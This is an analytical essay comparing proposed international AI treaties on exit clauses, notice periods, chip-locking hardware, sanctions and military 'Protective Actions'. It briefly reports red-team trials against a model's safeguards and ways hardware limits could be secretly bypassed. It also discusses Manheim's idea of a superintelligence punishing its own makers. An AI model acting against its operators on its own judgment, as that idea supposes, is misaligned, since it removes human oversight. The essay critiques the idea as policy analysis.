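Governments are more willing to join an agreement they can leave. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that weaker states ask for an exit right as insurance against being outvoted later. In their data on 264 international organisations founded since 1944, 41% of those that decide unanimously had an exit clause at founding, compared with 57% of those that decide by majority and 77% of those that give some members more votes than others. The difference between unanimous and other organisations remained after they controlled for subject matter and differences in power among members, but it does not prove why negotiators included the clauses.

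Under the MIRI draft, most states would have good reason to want this insurance, because the United States and China could amend the agreement between themselves and the changes would take effect for everyone. India or Brazil, for example, would be accepting limits that those two countries could later tighten.

But an exit clause lets any member leave. Daßler and colleagues warn that such clauses can undermine organisations that provide a public good, and protection from an AI catastrophe would be a public good. A long notice period can reduce this risk. Koremenos and Nau (2010) found in *Exit, No Exit* that agreements tend to have longer notice periods when their members are more tempted to break them.

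A long notice period for withdrawal does not necessarily deter states from joining. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, although few such agreements exist. One explanation is that the notice period also binds other members, so states have less reason to fear that others will leave suddenly. The study also found that states prefer the kinds of exit clause they have signed before, perhaps because the same legal advisers work on many treaties.

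Long notice periods for withdrawal usually do little harm to the parties to an environmental agreement. In an AI agreement, a state may need to leave because an outsider is catching up, and every extra month of notice would help the outsider. But longer notice would also protect that state against a partner leaving to get ahead.

Negotiators can also limit how long the agreement lasts. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that states use fixed terms more when they are less certain about the future and more averse to risk. Both conditions would probably apply to AI.

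### Five years or no end date

Finke proposes a five-year compute cap. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any party could leave earlier on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events.

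Finke leaves the conditions for later because nobody yet knows how to write good ones. For example, the parties might require a powerful model that resists attempts to make it produce harmful content. In a trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking such a system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the test was opened to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The parties could instead wait for a long period without serious AI incidents, but then someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause one.

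A five-year term would also create a deadline. Companies that expected the cap to lapse could spend the last year buying chips and preparing large training runs, and lobbyists would know when to press governments not to renew it.

The MIRI draft has no end date, but it lets a party leave by citing extraordinary events and giving twelve months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to help inspectors certify that it would be unable to train or use dangerous AI. It would hand over or permanently disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

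The other parties could still take "Protective Actions" against a state that has left if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These actions range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing data centres. The same rules apply to states that never joined.

On paper, then, a state that left MIRI's agreement would have no chips left to race with. In practice, a government that left in order to race would refuse to give them up, and MIRI acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. The outcome would depend on whether the other parties were willing to use force.

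### When an outsider starts to build

Finke bases the four-month notice period on the fastest data centre construction so far, which he uses as a guide to how quickly an outsider with enough chips could build one. A party that gave notice on the first day of construction would therefore be free of the cap by the time the outsider could start training. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre, which would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, should take twelve months to build.

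In an invented example, the outsider starts building in month 0, finishes in month 4 and needs three months of training to reach the cap. It catches up with the parties in month 7 and then continues training past the cap. The table shows when the cap would stop binding a party that gave notice as soon as it discovered the site, and how much computing the outsider would have used by then. The last column applies the notice period from the MIRI draft to the same cap.

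| Party discovers the site | Free after 4 months' notice | Free after 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | month 5 (outsider at a third of the cap) | month 13 (3 times the cap) |
| Month 4 | month 8 (1.3 times the cap) | month 16 (4 times the cap) |

With four months' notice, a party that discovered the site early would stay ahead, and one that discovered it late would be free of the agreement a month after the outsider caught up. With twelve months' notice, the outsider would have been ahead for at least six months by the time either party was free. If construction became faster, even four months could be too long.

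At the rate of improvement METR measured, the length of the tasks the outsider's models could complete would grow 2.2-fold during Finke's four-month notice period and tenfold during MIRI's twelve-month one. The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026, so an outsider that started level with them would reach about 58 hours by the end of Finke's period and 270 by the end of MIRI's. These figures are probably too high for an outsider, because METR's trend comes from companies that were rapidly adding computing power and learning from one another.

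Finke's proposal protects the parties by letting them race, but it does little to stop the outsider. If every party gave notice when the outsider began construction, the agreement would end four months later, even if the outsider never finished the building. The parties could avoid ending it unnecessarily by waiting until they were sure of the outsider's intentions, but they would then have to wait longer before they could race.

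MIRI intends the parties to stop an outsider rather than leave and compete with it. They would first try to keep chips from the outsider, then impose sanctions, and as a last resort sabotage or attack its data centre. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations is so low that, by its figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass it in less than three hours. The parties would therefore have to discover the data centre and stop the outsider within the four months that construction takes.

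If a party left to gain an advantage, Finke's proposal would let the others give notice on the same day, so all would be free of the cap at the same time. The departing state could spend the four-month notice period building data centres, but so could the others. A state would therefore have reason to leave only if it expected to do better in an open race than under the cap.

A party to MIRI's agreement that kept its chips and ignored the notice period could move much faster. With 100,000 H100s, a training run a hundred times larger than the cap would take about twelve days. MIRI acknowledges that breakout time is short if chips still exist. Destroying the chips and closing the factories that make them might extend it to a decade or more, but people could no longer use the AI they already have.

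Negotiators could make the rules for leaving depend on the reason. A party that left by choice might have to give twelve months' notice, but a party could exceed the cap immediately if another was proven to have violated the agreement or if an outsider was close to the cap. The 1936 naval treaty had an escalator clause of this kind. The parties would have to agree on what counted as proof, though, and a government that wanted to race would have reason to exaggerate what it had seen.

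Some obligations could also continue after exit. The Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged nuclear exporters to reserve the right to reclaim equipment from a buyer that left the NPT. An AI agreement could similarly let members lease chips that they would have to return if they left, although the owner would still have to get the chips back.

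### Penalties, payments and who must join first

The strongest peaceful penalty in the MIRI draft is restricting chip sales to outsiders. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and outsiders would need special permission to buy any chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the main processors in modern phones and laptops. This would affect much of the electronics trade, whereas the Montreal Protocol's trade limits covered a few chemicals and products containing them.

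Such a penalty would be severe for a country that imports all its chips, but most of those countries are too far behind to build frontier AI soon. The ban would do less against China, the outsider that would matter most, because China makes some of its own chips. Suppliers would also lose one of their largest markets.

Access to AI could be a reward for joining. Aarne and Petrie suggest that leading states could share their models on secure chips, so that other countries could use them privately without being able to copy them or remove their safeguards. The leading states could make this access permanent, but then a country could leave the agreement and keep using the models. If access ended when a country left, its companies and hospitals would depend on the goodwill of foreign governments, so weaker states would probably insist on permanent access.

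An agreement could also take effect only once certain states had ratified it, so that no state had to limit its AI development while a rival did not. Requiring only a minimum number of ratifications would work poorly, because a hundred states without frontier AI would matter less than either the United States or China. MIRI argues that both must join. The main chip-producing countries would also have to cooperate. Taiwan, one of them, could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for nuclear material through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

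Every state on a list of required members can block the agreement or demand something for joining. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. A shorter list would give fewer states this power, but the United States and China would have to be on it.

### Chips that enforce the limit

An agreement could build its limits into AI chips instead of relying on governments to keep their promises. Aarne and Petrie propose adding a secure processor to each chip and sealing both in a case that disables them if someone tampers with it. The processor could report the chip's activity or block forbidden jobs. Parties would change the rules through software updates, which the chip would accept only if all or most parties had signed them.

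A government could not suddenly abandon a limit like this. It could start making chips without the lock, but that would take time and give the others a chance to respond. No country can yet make frontier AI chips entirely on its own.

A working lock is safer than a promise, but a lock that one country can secretly bypass may be more dangerous, because that country could race while its rivals' chips still obeyed the rules. In the first example of Aarne and Petrie's test given earlier, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74% chance of winning the race. If chips only report what they do, rivals can respond as soon as they detect a violation, so the first to cheat might have a 55% chance. A secret flaw in the lock might raise that to 80%, which would make cheating worthwhile. The 55% and 80% are invented for illustration.

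Chips could instead enforce the limit only while other parties complied, but it is difficult to decide who could release them from it. If every party had to sign, a cheating party could block the release by refusing. The limit would achieve nothing if any party could release its own chips at once. One compromise is to have the chips enforce a notice period, so that each party could release its own chips only after a fixed delay, during which every other party receives a warning.

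MIRI mentions a harsher option that it left out of its draft, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's data centres. This would remove most of the gain from leaving, but each government would give its main rival a way to cripple much of its economy. In a crisis, either might use the switch first for fear that the other was about to.

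None of these systems is ready for use between rivals. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 it knew of no significant progress since. Chip production would also need checking. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished chips. That would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips but less than a 10% chance of detecting a batch of 100, and someone trying to steal a model might need only one compromised chip.

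### Punishment by the superintelligence itself

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests a different way to deter cheating. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained by it. The superintelligence that the cheater had built would carry out the punishment. If it shared widely held human values and knew about the agreement, it might refuse to reward its makers or might act against them.

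The agreement would be easy to make and hard to keep out of the text used to train future systems. But it would deter only developers who expected their AI to care about other people's agreements. A government might believe it could build a system that obeyed no one else. Manheim answers that such a system would be untrustworthy and disastrous for its makers too. That may be true, but a government willing to break a treaty may not believe it.

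States tend to disagree about who broke an agreement first, as the United States and Russia did over the INF Treaty, and a superintelligence would have to decide which side was right. The idea also requires AI that will act against the people running it, which many safety researchers are trying to prevent. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least slightly, which seems about right.

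### Sovereignty, war and who would sign

The MIRI draft would give the United States and China great power over other countries' research. A French company that wanted to train a model just above the 10²² threshold, for example, would have to disclose its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Both countries could also interview French AI researchers. MIRI argues that uncontrolled AI development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than these measures do, but this argument will not reassure a government that distrusts either country.

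Finke's proposal requires the parties to give up less, because it relies mainly on their concern for their reputations. He puts sovereignty ahead of easy verification because, he argues, a government that feels trapped is more likely to break the agreement. But governments that could verify little about each other's compliance would have less reason to trust one another.

MIRI's Protective Actions could start a war. The parties would promise not to treat these actions as aggression, but a state outside the agreement would have made no such promise and might have nuclear weapons. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that building a data centre counts as an armed attack. MIRI cites the June 2025 attacks on Iran as a precedent. Those attacks damaged the nuclear sites but left Iran's enriched uranium unaccounted for, and a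 second war followed within a year.

The definitions in the MIRI draft add to the danger. The draft assumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That would include a company in a non-party state that trained an ordinary chatbot on the scale of DeepSeek's V3, and the parties could consider attacking its data centre. They would have to try peaceful measures first except in an emergency, and the Executive Council would review any attack. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself.

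Supporters can reply that states already threaten force over dangerous weapons, and that clear rules could prevent miscalculation, which is MIRI's reason for writing the threat down. The threat might deter a small country with one large data centre. Against the United States or China, it would be a threat of war between nuclear powers, which the other side might not believe.

Both proposals would require governments to see the danger very differently than they do now. Finke assumes that they would compare the risk from AI with the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s. MIRI wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. The United States would also lose its lead by halting, which is one reason opponents of a halt call restraint suicidal. Finke's agreement would be easier to sign because it requires less and lets a party leave sooner, but a government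 that saw little danger would still have no reason to accept the cap.

MIRI describes a path that starts with smaller steps and adds limits only later. One early step is secure communication between American and Chinese officials, which resembles the incident channel the two countries agreed to in September 2026. They have not agreed to other early steps, such as telling each other where their data centres are and giving notice of large training runs.
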